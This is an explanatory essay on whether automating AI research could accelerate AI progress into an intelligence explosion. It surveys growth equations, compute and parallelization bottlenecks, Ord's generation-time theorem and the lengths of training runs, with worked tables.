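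Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 digital copies replaced each employee, with each copy thinking 30 times as fast as a person and compute still growing at its recent rate. The researchers guessed that AI progress would be between 2 and 20 times as fast, but stressed how unsure they were.

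Most of them said the main limit was the time needed to run experiments. One said experiments were already waiting for compute, so more labour wouldn't help enormously. They expected small experiments to gain more than large ones, since programming accounts for most of a small experiment's cost. But small experiments can mislead. Training on human ratings works with GPT-3 but might not have improved GPT-2, so researchers who tested it only on small models could have given up on it.

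The researchers also said AI could reduce the waiting by monitoring experiments constantly, stopping unpromising ones early and catching subtle mistakes before a run begins. One thought that avoiding experiments built on a confused question would save a great deal. Others expected less benefit from choosing experiments better, because good researchers already choose well and noisy results limit how much anyone can learn from past experiments.

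Amdahl's law converts their guesses into the share of research time spent waiting. If the 30-fold gain in thinking speed were the only change, a 20-fold speed-up would mean that waiting takes up only about 2% of research time today, and a twofold speed-up would mean about 48%. The speed-up METR estimated is consistent with either share, because even a company that spends 48% of its time waiting could work up to about twice as fast by speeding up the rest of its work.

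## Many automated researchers at once

Once AI systems can do every task in AI research, human labor no longer limits its pace. Progress then speeds up if the growing number of automated researchers more than offsets the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

### The growth equation

Most models of this process use Jones's equation. Applied to AI software, it reads

rate of improvement of A = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

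A is the level of the software, measured by how many AI researchers each chip can run. L is research labour, δ is a constant, and λ and β are the parallelization and difficulty exponents. Three steps show when progress accelerates:

1. Divide both sides by A to get the percentage growth rate, δ × L^λ × A^(−β).
2. After full automation, all the labour comes from AI running on a fixed amount of compute C, so L = C × A.
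3. Substitute this into the growth rate, which becomes δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β).

The growth rate rises as the software improves if λ is greater than β, stays constant if they are equal, and falls if λ is smaller. Each doubling of the software takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that λ is 0.6 and that the first doubling takes one month.

| β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
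|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.81 times | 0.15 months | 4.7 months |
| 0.6 | the same | 1 month | 10 months |
| 0.9 | 1.23 times | 6.5 months | 30.3 months |

In the first row, infinitely many doublings would take only 5.3 months in total, so the model must stop being accurate before then.

C affects how fast research progresses but not whether it accelerates. A ten-year delay might create a surplus, with 54 times as many chips available. At a λ of 0.6, research would then start about 11 times as fast, but it would slow down from there if λ were below β.

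The ratio λ/β determines whether progress accelerates, but not how sharply. If λ is 0.2 and β is 0.1, the ratio is the same as in the first row of the table, but the ten doublings take 7.5 months instead of 4.7.

Papers on this subject use r for different quantities. In Forethought's first report, r is λ/β. Davidson and Houlden use r for that ratio multiplied by the weight of labour in research, and a third model has two different r's. Comparing the models by λ and β avoids the confusion.

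### How much progress in a year

Davidson and Houlden add compute for experiments to the equation. In their model, research effort is L^0.5 × C^0.5, so doubling labour while compute stays fixed raises effort by only 41%. Progress then accelerates if λ/2 is greater than β. Their central values, 0.6 for λ and 0.25 for β, just meet this condition, so each doubling would take about 97% as long as the last.

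Their simulation starts when a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. They collected several estimates of how much faster software would then improve.

| Method | Speed-up in software progress |
|---|---|
| Five researchers' guesses of the total effect | 10 times |
| The same researchers' guesses, source by source | 28 times |
| Researchers' guesses of how much they would lose with a tenth of the compute | 21 times |
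| The growth equation | 15 times |

The growth equation's 15-fold speed-up is the product of two smaller ones. Having 30 times as many researchers makes progress 2.8 times as fast, because both λ and the fixed compute reduce the gain. Thinking 30 times as fast makes progress 5.5 times as fast, because λ doesn't apply to thinking speed. So even if the extra copies added nothing, progress would still be 5.5 times as fast. But the equation has no minimum time for an experiment, so it implies that researchers who thought a million times as fast would make progress a thousand times as fast, however long their training runs took.

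Davidson and Houlden chose a range of 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8. They set it below most of the estimates partly because weaker AI systems would already have found some of the easier improvements.

Progress accelerates after this first jump only if the ratio of half of λ to β is above 1. The estimate of this ratio comes from one measurement that was adjusted five times.

| Step | Ratio |
|---|---|
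| Progress in image recognition for each doubling of researchers | 1.4 |
| Better software makes AI more capable, not just cheaper | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training run | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger computers to design new methods for | 1.7 |
| Some easy gains are gone by 2030 | 1.2 |

The result is close to 1, and each adjustment is a judgement. Leaving out only the second step would lower it to about 0.6, and progress would slow. Davidson and Houlden report that counting efficiency alone still gives a ratio of 1 to 2, but that calculation also leaves out the last three deductions. They use a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which gives about a 60% chance that progress accelerates at first.

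Software progress can't accelerate forever, because there must be a limit to how well any program can use a given computer. The paper compares training a human-level AI researcher, which it assumes takes 10^28 operations, with a person's lifetime of learning, which takes about 10^24. This suggests that software could become 10,000 times more efficient just by matching people. It might improve further, because a human brain learns from little data, much of it irrelevant to AI research, and its cells can send signals only so fast. The paper allows for between 6 and 16 tenfold improvements in total, but describes the upper part of this range as largely guesswork. In the simulation, the ratio falls steadily to zero as software approaches the limit.

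| Amount of AI progress | Chance within one year | Chance within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least three years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least ten years' worth | 18% | 12% |

A year's worth of progress means a year of total AI progress at the 2020–2024 pace, half of which came from compute. Since the simulation holds compute fixed, three years' worth of total progress requires six years' worth of software progress at its usual pace.

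The 57% chance of three years' progress in one year depends much more on the initial speed-up than on any later acceleration. Software that improves six times as fast as before for a year delivers that much progress without accelerating further. Davidson and Houlden treat each doubling between 2 and 32 as equally likely, which implies a 60% chance that the initial speed-up is above six. Someone who expects a ratio below 1 could therefore still accept the 57%, but someone who expects an initial speed-up of three could accept it only if they also expected progress to accelerate quickly. Acceleration matters more for the 18% chance of ten years' progress in one year, which requires an average speed-up of 20.

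In a variant where AI speeds up research gradually before full automation, the chance of ten years' progress in one year rises to 32%. This variant looks more like 2026, when AI was already speeding up research. But Davidson and Houlden think the higher figure probably comes from the more favourable values they used in this variant.

The scenario leaves out pauses to test systems for safety or to let people understand them, but it also leaves out growth in compute, which would speed up progress. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, include other parts of the economy. In their model, progress in one field makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth accelerates without limit if these two feedback loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple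 simulation, automating all software research and only 5% of research elsewhere leads to infinite growth within six years. They find that tasks AI can't yet do don't prevent this, as long as AI takes them over fast enough.

### Better researchers and more researchers

The standard equation treats a more capable AI as equivalent to a larger number of weaker ones. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) finds this implausible. It implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

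Tadepalli separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much research AI produces per unit of compute on those tasks. Suppose a 1% improvement in AI technology raises efficiency by η% and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ%. A software intelligence explosion then requires both

λ × η > β and λ × μ > (1 − σ) × β

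where σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks. If only efficiency improves fast enough, the tasks left to people hold everything back. If only capability does, a fixed amount of AI labour has to cover more and more tasks, so each gets less of it.

The remaining human tasks limit research speed much less when σ is higher. If people still have to do a tenth of the tasks and AI labour is unlimited, then with σ at zero, research can go at most ten times as fast as with people alone, as in Amdahl's law. With σ at 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, the limit is about 370 times.

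Tadepalli estimates capability by combining the growth of METR's time horizon with the lengths of METR's 96 test tasks. If research tasks follow the same pattern, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people. The figure ranges from 30% to 73% across the patterns Tadepalli considers. Tadepalli estimates efficiency by comparing how fast AI gets cheaper at a fixed task with how fast laboratories add staff. Efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year and staff about 2.4-fold, which puts the efficiency estimate barely above the threshold of 1.

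| | Best estimate | 95% interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both | – | – | 49% |

Tadepalli warns that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, since the simulations only span the published evidence. The finding that efficiency is usually the weaker of the two is more robust, and holds in 80% of the simulations. Knowing how fast efficiency improves would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

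In this model, compute means only the chips that run the AI researchers, so the model doesn't cover shortages of chips for experiments or time spent waiting for experiments to finish.

### A ceiling on useful researchers

In all these models, a large enough workforce can make research arbitrarily fast. The futurist Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that large numbers of agents working in parallel will make AI dramatically more capable. Trammell formalizes a similar doubt with a parallelization ceiling, the most effort that research can use productively at one time.

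If P is the ceiling, the smaller of L and P replaces L in the growth equation. Suppose a company replaces 1,000 human researchers with a million AI copies that think at the same speed. With a λ of 0.6 and no ceiling, research goes about 63 times as fast as it did with the humans. If only 10,000 copies can find useful work, it goes about four times as fast.

The ceiling can rise as tools improve. Trammell's example is Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents so that one project can use more compute at once. But finding ways to raise the ceiling is also research, so it may be hard to divide.

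The number of AI researchers could quickly reach such a ceiling. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if effective compute kept growing tenfold a year, the same cost would cover 18 times as many AI researchers after slightly more than a year. They note that the true number may be somewhat lower, because part of that growth comes from higher spending. Tools for coordinating research would have to improve at a similar pace to keep all the added researchers useful.

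Suppose each doubling of the software multiplies the ceiling by 2^φ. Once the ceiling limits research, P replaces L and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λφ−β). Progress then accelerates only if λφ is greater than β. The table uses λ = 0.6 and β = 0.3, and again assumes the first doubling takes a month.

| φ | What happens to the ceiling | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Ten doublings |
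|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rises as fast as the number of AI researchers | 0.81 times | 4.7 months |
| 0.75 | Rises more slowly, but outpaces the difficulty of ideas | 0.90 times | 6.5 months |
| 0.5 | Just keeps up with the difficulty of ideas | the same | 10 months |
| 0 | Stays where it is | 1.23 times | 30.3 months |

The first three rows correspond to Trammell's three cases. If the ceiling rises at least as fast as research labour, the standard result holds. If it rises more slowly but still fast enough, there is a slower explosion. In the third case, automation may permanently raise the growth rate, but progress doesn't keep accelerating. In the last row, progress slows even though λ is twice β.

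In this model, past growth rates can therefore rule out an explosion but can't show that one will happen. If software has improved more slowly than research effort has grown, AI researchers on fixed hardware won't cause an explosion, with or without a ceiling. If software has improved faster, whether an explosion happens also depends on φ, which nobody has measured.

Trammell expects automation itself to raise the ceiling greatly, because AI copies can share knowledge easily. Davidson and Houlden suggest that copies could eventually exchange their internal states directly, not just text, and guess that better coordination might be worth a factor of 3 to 10. AI could also speed up research without adding researchers. Trammell notes that each copy could become more intelligent, that AI models presumably won't leave to start competing companies, and that developers could eventually train them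 to think more differently from each other than people do.

In 2025, before Trammell's article appeared, Tom Davidson discussed a related idea, an equation in which more research effort brings roughly proportional gains at first and then almost none, because experiments must be run one after another. He accepted that such a bottleneck would apply to some extent, but objected that the same equation would make it pointless to expand research in other sciences beyond some size, which had never happened. He also thought one would have to choose the numbers carefully to get large gains up to today's level of effort and only small gains beyond it.

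The historical objection is weaker than it sounds, because human research may never have come near a ceiling. It grew slowly enough for universities, journals and software tools to grow with it, and nobody has multiplied a field's workforce by a thousand within a year. Davidson's second point is stronger, because Trammell gives no reason to think the ceiling is close to the present level. If the ceiling were a million researchers instead of 10,000, research in the earlier example would still go 63 times as fast, and the ceiling would matter only later.

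### Three imaginary companies

Greenblatt and Lifland ask how badly a company would do with much less labour than a normal one. They imagine three companies that get the same total compute but different amounts of time to use it, so a company with less time has more chips.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
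| Their ability | None above today's median | Mixed | All world-class |
| Chips (H100s) | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company of the near future. AutomatedCorp represents the same company after it automated its research, with AI researchers who think 50 times as fast, so one calendar year feels like 50 to them.

Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. AutomatedCorp has a similar advantage over NormalCorp, with a larger increase in staff, so they expect it to progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and their best guess is 20 times. Someone who expects a much smaller speedup has to explain why gaining labour would help so much less than losing it would hurt.

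Davidson and Houlden's equation gives similar figures. If everyone were equally able, NormalCorp would make progress about 11 times as fast as SlowCorp, and AutomatedCorp about 23 times as fast as NormalCorp. The agreement provides only weak support, because the equation's weights for labour and compute are also largely guesses.

One possible explanation is that research has already reached the point where more labour stops helping. Greenblatt and Lifland counter this by imagining aliens who think 50 times slower than people and have no researchers better than our median. If the aliens compared their own company with ours, they too might wrongly assume that faster and better researchers would add little. Without specific evidence that returns fall off at the human level, we have no more reason than the aliens to assume that they do.

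Researchers at AI companies say they want more compute, which is some evidence of this kind. The aliens might not ask for more, because they would hardly have time to program experiments for the chips they had. But the researchers' demand shows only that compute already matters at the human level, not that more labour would be useless.

Another objection is that AI developers have built their methods around roughly the present mix of people and chips, so any company that suddenly had a very different mix would do badly at first. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips for each researcher, and one commenter asked what anyone would do with so many. Its staff couldn't carry out a normal training run, because the run would take longer than the week they have.

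The commenter suggested that if AI research had developed under SlowCorp's conditions from the start, training runs would be far more parallel and might finish in a day. Developers would also have automated much of the work of choosing settings and comparing results. SlowCorp would still be slower than NormalCorp, but nobody can say by how much.

This objection weakens the case for a 20-fold speed-up. Part of SlowCorp's disadvantage comes from the sudden change, so the comparison overstates the lasting benefit of more labour. AutomatedCorp would also start with methods designed for scarce labour and plentiful chips. It could redesign them quickly, since its researchers could do about four years of thinking in a month, but it would have to test the new methods on the same chips.

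Another commenter thought 10 times was more likely than 20, because a thousand research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times over. A third suggested modelling research as a tree of discoveries. Changing the size of the workforce makes little difference if the tree is deep and narrow, but if it is wide, companies can get around a slow step by trying something else. Greenblatt doubted that such simple models would add much. They would at least show where people disagree, since a guess of 5 or 20 times usually depends on an unstated assumption about the tree's shape.

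### A shortage of compute

AutomatedCorp's 200,000 researchers would have one chip each, so they couldn't test many ideas even if they all had good ones. This is a compute bottleneck rather than a serial one, because more chips would relieve it.

Economists often describe how well one input can replace another with the formula

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute and L is research labour, all equal to 1 at the start. If ρ is zero, the formula becomes the one Davidson and Houlden use, and more labour always raises Y. If ρ is negative and K stays at 1, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so Y cannot exceed 2^(−1/ρ). For a ρ of −0.2, that limit is 2^5, or 32.

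| ρ | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | With a million times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 times | 1,000 times | no limit |
| −0.1 | 18 times | 109 times | 1,024 times |
| −0.2 | 10 times | 24 times | 32 times |
| −0.4 | 4.9 times | 5.6 times | 5.7 times |
| −1 | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |

Epoch AI used a value of about −0.4, from a study of American manufacturing, to argue that a software intelligence explosion would soon slow down. In a Forethought note on compute bottlenecks, Davidson puts economists' estimates between −1.2 and −0.15. At −0.4, even an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers could not speed up software progress to six times today's rate.

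Davidson gives several reasons to expect a weaker bottleneck in AI research. Economists usually see the ratio of labour to capital change by about a factor of two, while full automation could change it by a factor of thousands. Their estimates also cover larger workforces, not smarter or faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one.

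Estimates over longer periods also tend to put ρ closer to zero. Jones suggests this is because firms eventually invent ways of working that suit their new mix of inputs. Davidson argues that very fast AI researchers might do this in days or weeks. That seems plausible for reorganising code and small experiments, but less so for changes that need a full training run to test.

Davidson also considers a limit below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, which suggests a ρ between −0.2 and 0. He argues that with unlimited intelligent labour, a company could improve every part of its software, stop bad experiments early and learn more from small ones. It might also find a route to better AI that needs few large experiments. These estimates rely on his own judgement and conversations with researchers, so a sceptic can reasonably reject them.

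Davidson says the exact value of ρ within that range makes little difference until labour has grown by a factor of about 100,000, but the table suggests that it matters sooner. With 1,000 times the labour, which full automation might provide on the first day, research goes 32 times as fast if ρ is zero but only 10 times as fast if ρ is −0.2.

### Which experiments count

The history of AI offers a better objection to the formula. Over 13 years, compute for AI experiments grew about a hundred-million-fold, while research labour grew perhaps a thousand- to ten-thousand-fold. One commenter argued that if the two were poor substitutes, compute should by now be so plentiful that more of it would hardly help, and companies would be spending a shrinking share of their budgets on it, but that share is not shrinking.

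Davidson accepted this argument if K stands for compute, but not if it stands for the number of experiments close in size to the largest training run. The largest runs have grown at least as fast as total compute, so a company can run no more of these experiments than it could a decade ago. A shortage of large experiments would explain why companies keep buying chips.

His own note also contains a reply to this version. If large experiments were essential, progress should have slowed as the number of researchers grew and there were fewer such experiments per researcher, but it didn't. Researchers may be able to learn enough from small experiments instead, and more efficient algorithms let them run more of these on the same chips.

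Whether progress accelerates can depend on which experiments we count. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) measures research effort as an average of the growth in researchers, compute for experiments and compute for running AI, weighted by how much companies spend on each. A simplified version gives researchers and experiments equal weight. In Tadepalli's data, efficiency doubles about 1.33 times a year and staff about 1.24 times. At the rates Genewein and colleagues give, compute doubles about 1.9 times a year.

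| What counts as experiments | Doublings of experiments per year | Doublings of total effort per year | λ/β | Half of λ/β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All compute | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| Only large experiments | 0 | 0.62 | 2.1 | 1.07 |

With hardware fixed, only the labour half of research effort can grow, so progress accelerates only if the value in the last column is above 1. If all compute counts, much of the past progress came from an input that would stop growing, so progress slows. If only large experiments count, researchers made the same progress without any growth in that input, and could barely sustain an acceleration. Doubling both results to allow for new abilities, as Davidson and Houlden do, still leaves the all-compute result below 1. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* recommends that laboratories publish how much they spend on compute for experiments, which would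 help settle the question.

Davidson put the chance of a large explosion at 10–40% after allowing for compute bottlenecks. He defined a large explosion as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute in under a year without more hardware, which equals five years of progress at tenfold a year. Four months later, he and Houlden put the chance of three years' progress at 57% and the chance of ten years' progress at 18%. The upper part of his earlier range lies between those two estimates.

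### Getting more from each experiment

Choosing better experiments can let researchers learn more from a fixed amount of compute. If AI researchers learned twice as much as human researchers from the same chips, a company would in effect have twice as many chips for its experiments. If compute had limited progress to 32 times its old pace, the limit would rise to 64 times.

The gain would be much smaller for a company whose researchers are still people. In interviews that Davidson and Houlden cite, AI researchers guessed that they would progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute. If the same relationship holds in the other direction, doubling their compute would make them only about 17% faster.

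Saving compute doesn't always save time. Suppose an expert needs 12 week-long experiments and an AI needs only 5. If each experiment depends on the one before, the AI finishes seven weeks sooner. If the experiments can all run at once, both finish in a week, and the AI saves compute but no time.

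## The time each new generation of AI takes

When an AI system finds a better training method, someone must train a new model with it to get a more capable system, which can then do better research. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the time each cycle takes the "generation time". The term comes from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions, where it means the average time between a parent and its child, one infection and the next, or one fission and the next.

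The growth equation in the previous section has no generation time, so it assumes that every small improvement immediately helps to produce the next one. This simplification is often harmless. In audio feedback between a microphone and a speaker 30 metres apart, for example, the sound gets louder about every tenth of a second, the time it takes to travel between them. A continuous model works well for steps that short, but each new generation of AI takes months.

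Suppose capability starts at 1 and grows at a yearly rate equal to the square of its current level. If growth is continuous, capability after t years is 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite after one year. If a new generation instead arrives once a year and adds the square of the previous generation's capability, capability reaches 2 after one year, then 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. This is much faster than exponential growth, but capability never becomes infinite.

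### Ord's theorem

Let T_n be the time the nth generation takes and ΔA_n the amount it adds to capability A. Ord proves that capability goes to infinity in finite time if and only if

Σ T_n < ∞ and Σ ΔA_n = ∞

Capability reaches infinity in a finite time if and only if the generation times add up to a finite number and the gains add up to infinity. Each generation adds a finite amount, so reaching infinity takes infinitely many generations, and these fit into a finite time only if their durations have a finite sum. If the gains have a finite sum, capability can never rise by more than that sum. If both conditions hold, infinitely many generations finish by some date, and capability passes every finite level before that date.

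If each generation of AI takes a fixed time, larger gains per generation can't make capability infinite in a finite time. Suppose each generation takes three months, and the first doubles capability, the second multiplies it by 4, the third by 8 and so on. Capability is 1,024 times its starting level after one year and about 69 billion times after two. The time per doubling falls towards zero, but capability is still finite after ten years, because that period contains only 40 generations and each multiplies capability by a finite amount.

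Generation times also have to shrink fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period. If the first generation takes one year and each later one takes half as long as the last, they all fit into two years. If the generations instead take one year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, about 12,400 of them fit into the first ten years, but their sum grows without limit, so no finite period can hold them all.

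The theorem is a poor guide to how fast capability changes over a few years. Two of Ord's examples show this when time is measured in years and capability starts at 1.

| | Generation n takes | Each generation | After slightly more than two years | Infinite? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huge gains | 1/n years | Multiplies A by 2^A | A number with 620 digits | Never |
| Tiny gains | 1/n^1.01 years | Adds 1/n | About 3 | After about 100 years |

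Anyone living through the first few decades would have far more reason to worry about the process that never becomes infinite.

A rising growth rate isn't enough to identify which kind of process is under way. If capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, the standard continuous equation would suggest that it becomes infinite within a finite time. But if the growth rate kept rising by 10 percentage points a month, capability would be about 310 times its starting level after a year, and finite at every later date.

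*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) discusses figures that OpenAI published on how badly 13 of its models predict computer code they haven't seen. This error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Progress can therefore speed up a lot even while developers still have to train each model. But the figures alone don't show whether OpenAI was making larger gains per generation or finishing generations sooner.

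### Solomonoff's example with a floor

In Solomonoff's law, described earlier, AI researchers keep doubling their own speed, and generation times shrink fast enough for that speed to become infinite in a finite time. The doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 months and so on, which add up to 48 months.

Now suppose that no generation can take less than three months.

| Doubling | Speed compared with the start | Finished without a floor | Finished with a three-month floor |
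|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 times | Month 24 | Month 24 |
| Second | 4 times | Month 36 | Month 36 |
| Third | 8 times | Month 42 | Month 42 |
| Fourth | 16 times | Month 45 | Month 45 |
| Fifth | 32 times | Month 46.5 | Month 48 |
| Sixth | 64 times | Month 47.3 | Month 51 |
| Ninth | 512 times | Month 47.9 | Month 60 |

At month 48, when speed would have become infinite without the floor, it is 32 times its starting level. By month 60, speed is 512 times its starting level. The floor rules out a singularity, but speed still grows 16-fold a year, compared with about 1.4-fold at the start.

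The height of the floor matters a great deal for takeoff speed.

| Shortest possible generation | Growth per year once generations are that short | Speed at month 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2 times | 16 times |
| 6 months | 4 times | 64 times |
| 3 months | 16 times | 512 times |
| 1 month | 4,096 times | 262,144 times |

Nobody expects infinite speed in practice, so it is more useful to compare how long AI takes to reach a physical limit. Suppose that limit allows a millionfold improvement, the low end of Davidson and Houlden's range for software. With no minimum time per generation, AI reaches the limit just before month 48. If each generation takes at least three months, AI reaches it at month 93, which gives people almost four more years to react.

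### What sets the floor

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero, but the minimum time varies widely between ways of improving AI. An AI can redesign the program around a finished model in seconds. Improving the main training run takes months. Designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest patterns on today's chips, takes decades.

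The fastest loop, in which an AI keeps rewriting the program around itself while the model stays the same, probably can't sustain an explosion alone. Ord expects its gains to run out quickly. Chip manufacture is too slow to produce an explosion within months, because factories take years to build. A software intelligence explosion therefore depends mostly on how quickly developers can train better models.

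Epoch AI has collected the lengths of training runs up to July 2025.

| Model | Announced | Training time | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 15 days | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 95 days | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 100 days | 5.0 × 10^25 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 89 days | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 90 days | 3.5 × 10^26 |

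In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that training times for leading language models had grown by about 40% a year since 2020. But the four later models in the table all trained for about three months. Grok 3 used 17 times as much compute as GPT-4 in slightly less time, so its developer must have used more or faster chips. In 2026, Chan and colleagues estimated that training runs took three months or more, which suggests that they hadn't become much shorter since.

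*The Longest Training Run*, by Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, explains why very long training runs aren't worthwhile. A developer who starts later can use better chips and algorithms, and may overtake one who started earlier. If chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate g per year, a run that has to finish by a fixed date achieves the most when it lasts 1/g years. If algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year and chips 1.35 times as cost-effective, g is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.4, and the best length is 8.6 months. Epoch AI's central estimate is also 8.6 months, with a range from 6.1 to 14.2 months.

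This is an upper limit on useful training time, and it falls as progress speeds up. If algorithms improved ten times as fast, the same formula would give a limit of about 32 days. A developer during a software intelligence explosion would therefore have good reasons to choose much shorter training runs than today's.

### Steps that have to happen in order

Some of the computation within a training run is sequential. In each training step, the chips process a batch of text, work out how to adjust the model's parameters, and adjust them. The next step has to start from the adjusted model. Within a step, the data also have to pass through the model's layers in order and then in reverse.

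Extra chips can process a larger batch in the same time, which reduces the number of training steps, but only up to a point. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) explain in *Data movement limits to frontier model training* that a larger batch gives a more accurate estimate of the best adjustment to the model, but that beyond some size more accuracy hardly helps. In a formula they discuss, a step with batch size b makes 1/(1 + B/b) of the most progress that any single step could, where B depends on how good the model already is. A step makes half of the maximum progress when b equals B and 91% when b is ten times B, so using ten times as many chips makes training less than twice as fast.

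Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated that, with the technology of 2024, these delays would make it impossible to finish a training run of more than about 10^31 operations in three months. Chips would start to lose much of their time waiting for data at around 10^28 operations. Dean forecast that the largest run in early 2027 would use 2 × 10^28 operations, a five-hundredth of the 10^31 limit. Training therefore takes months mostly because developers have a limited number of chips and want to use as much compute as they can, rather than because of sequential steps.

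A training run still has a minimum duration, however many chips it uses. If a run needed a million steps and each took at least a tenth of a second, it would take at least about 28 hours. Developers could lower the minimum with larger batches or with models with fewer, wider layers, but Erdil and Schneider-Joseph warn that both may be difficult.

Training by trial and error may have a longer minimum time. Liu and colleagues call a problem parallel if a manageable number of processors can solve it in a number of steps that grows only as a power of the logarithm of its size. If that power is 2, a problem with a million inputs takes about 400 steps. They call all other problems inherently serial. One example is finding the color of a cell far down in Rule 110, a pattern in which each row of black and white cells determines the next. There is probably no general way to do this without working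 through the rows above it.

Liu and colleagues argue that learning a strategy by trial and error is serial in much the same way. To measure how well a strategy works, a system has to play it out, and it usually can't know what the tenth situation will be without going through the first nine. Running many attempts at once gives a more reliable average but doesn't make each attempt any shorter.

This bottleneck could matter more as developers train AI on longer tasks. If each attempt takes eight hours and training needs 100 rounds, each building on the results of the last, training takes at least 33 days. A faster model would shorten the thinking in each attempt, but not the time spent waiting for a program or an experiment to finish. Developers can also save time by scoring unfinished attempts. Liu and colleagues mention shortcuts of this kind, which accept an approximate answer to reduce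 the number of sequential steps.

A generation also includes work before and after the main training run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) lists experiments at various scales, generating synthetic data, and training models that companies never release. Companies can do some of this while an earlier model is still training. Epoch AI notes that weeks or months often pass between the end of training and the model's announcement. That delay probably overstates the time needed for testing, because a company can use a new model for internal research before announcing it. But if the company wants to check that the model is safe first, testing becomes part of the generation time.

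### Retraining during a software intelligence explosion

With a fixed number of chips, developers can shorten training by finding algorithms that need less compute. In Forethought's report on automating AI research, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give an example in which training takes two months and algorithms then become 30 times as efficient. Developers could use the whole gain to train a more capable model, or they could train three times as fast, in 20 days, and use the remaining tenfold gain to improve the model. Progress can keep accelerating if each run is somewhat shorter than the last, so Eth and Davidson expect retraining to delay an intelligence explosion rather than prevent it.

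Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much retraining delays acceleration. It starts from a guess that software has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. To double the pace of the whole cycle, developers also have to halve the training time, which uses up one more doubling. Acceleration therefore takes six doublings instead of five, or 20% longer. Retraining slows the most explosive scenarios most. In an extreme scenario where one doubling would have been enough, acceleration takes two.

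A simulation in the same paper gives much longer delays. It starts at full automation, with software progress already about ten times as fast as in 2025, and calculates when software would become infinitely good.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Without retraining | With retraining, first run takes 30 days | With retraining, first run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
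| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

The delays are longer because training is still slow when the simulation begins. If AI takes over research gradually, developers have time to shorten their training runs beforehand, and the 20% estimate becomes more plausible. The gradual speed-up in 2026 fits that case better, though there is little public evidence that the leading companies have started to shorten their main runs.

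Both calculations allow training to become arbitrarily short. The simulation retrains a single AI continuously, so it has no generations. If each generation took some minimum time, Ord's theorem implies that software couldn't become infinitely good on any date in the table. The dates are more useful as rough estimates of when that minimum would start to limit progress.

Forethought acknowledges that retraining could cause a much longer delay if developers can't divide training among enough chips. Whether they can depends partly on the source of the efficiency gains. An algorithm that needs half as many training steps can finish in half the time. If an algorithm instead needs the same number of steps but less computation in each, training gets shorter only until communication delays between chips take up most of each step.

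Training can become much more efficient. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes a method for training a model that matches the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open model, with about a fiftieth of the compute. If all of that saving went into speed, a 100-day run would take two days. But Magic went on to train a better model with ten times as much compute. Companies that compete on capability will often make the same choice, so more efficient algorithms don't necessarily shorten generations.

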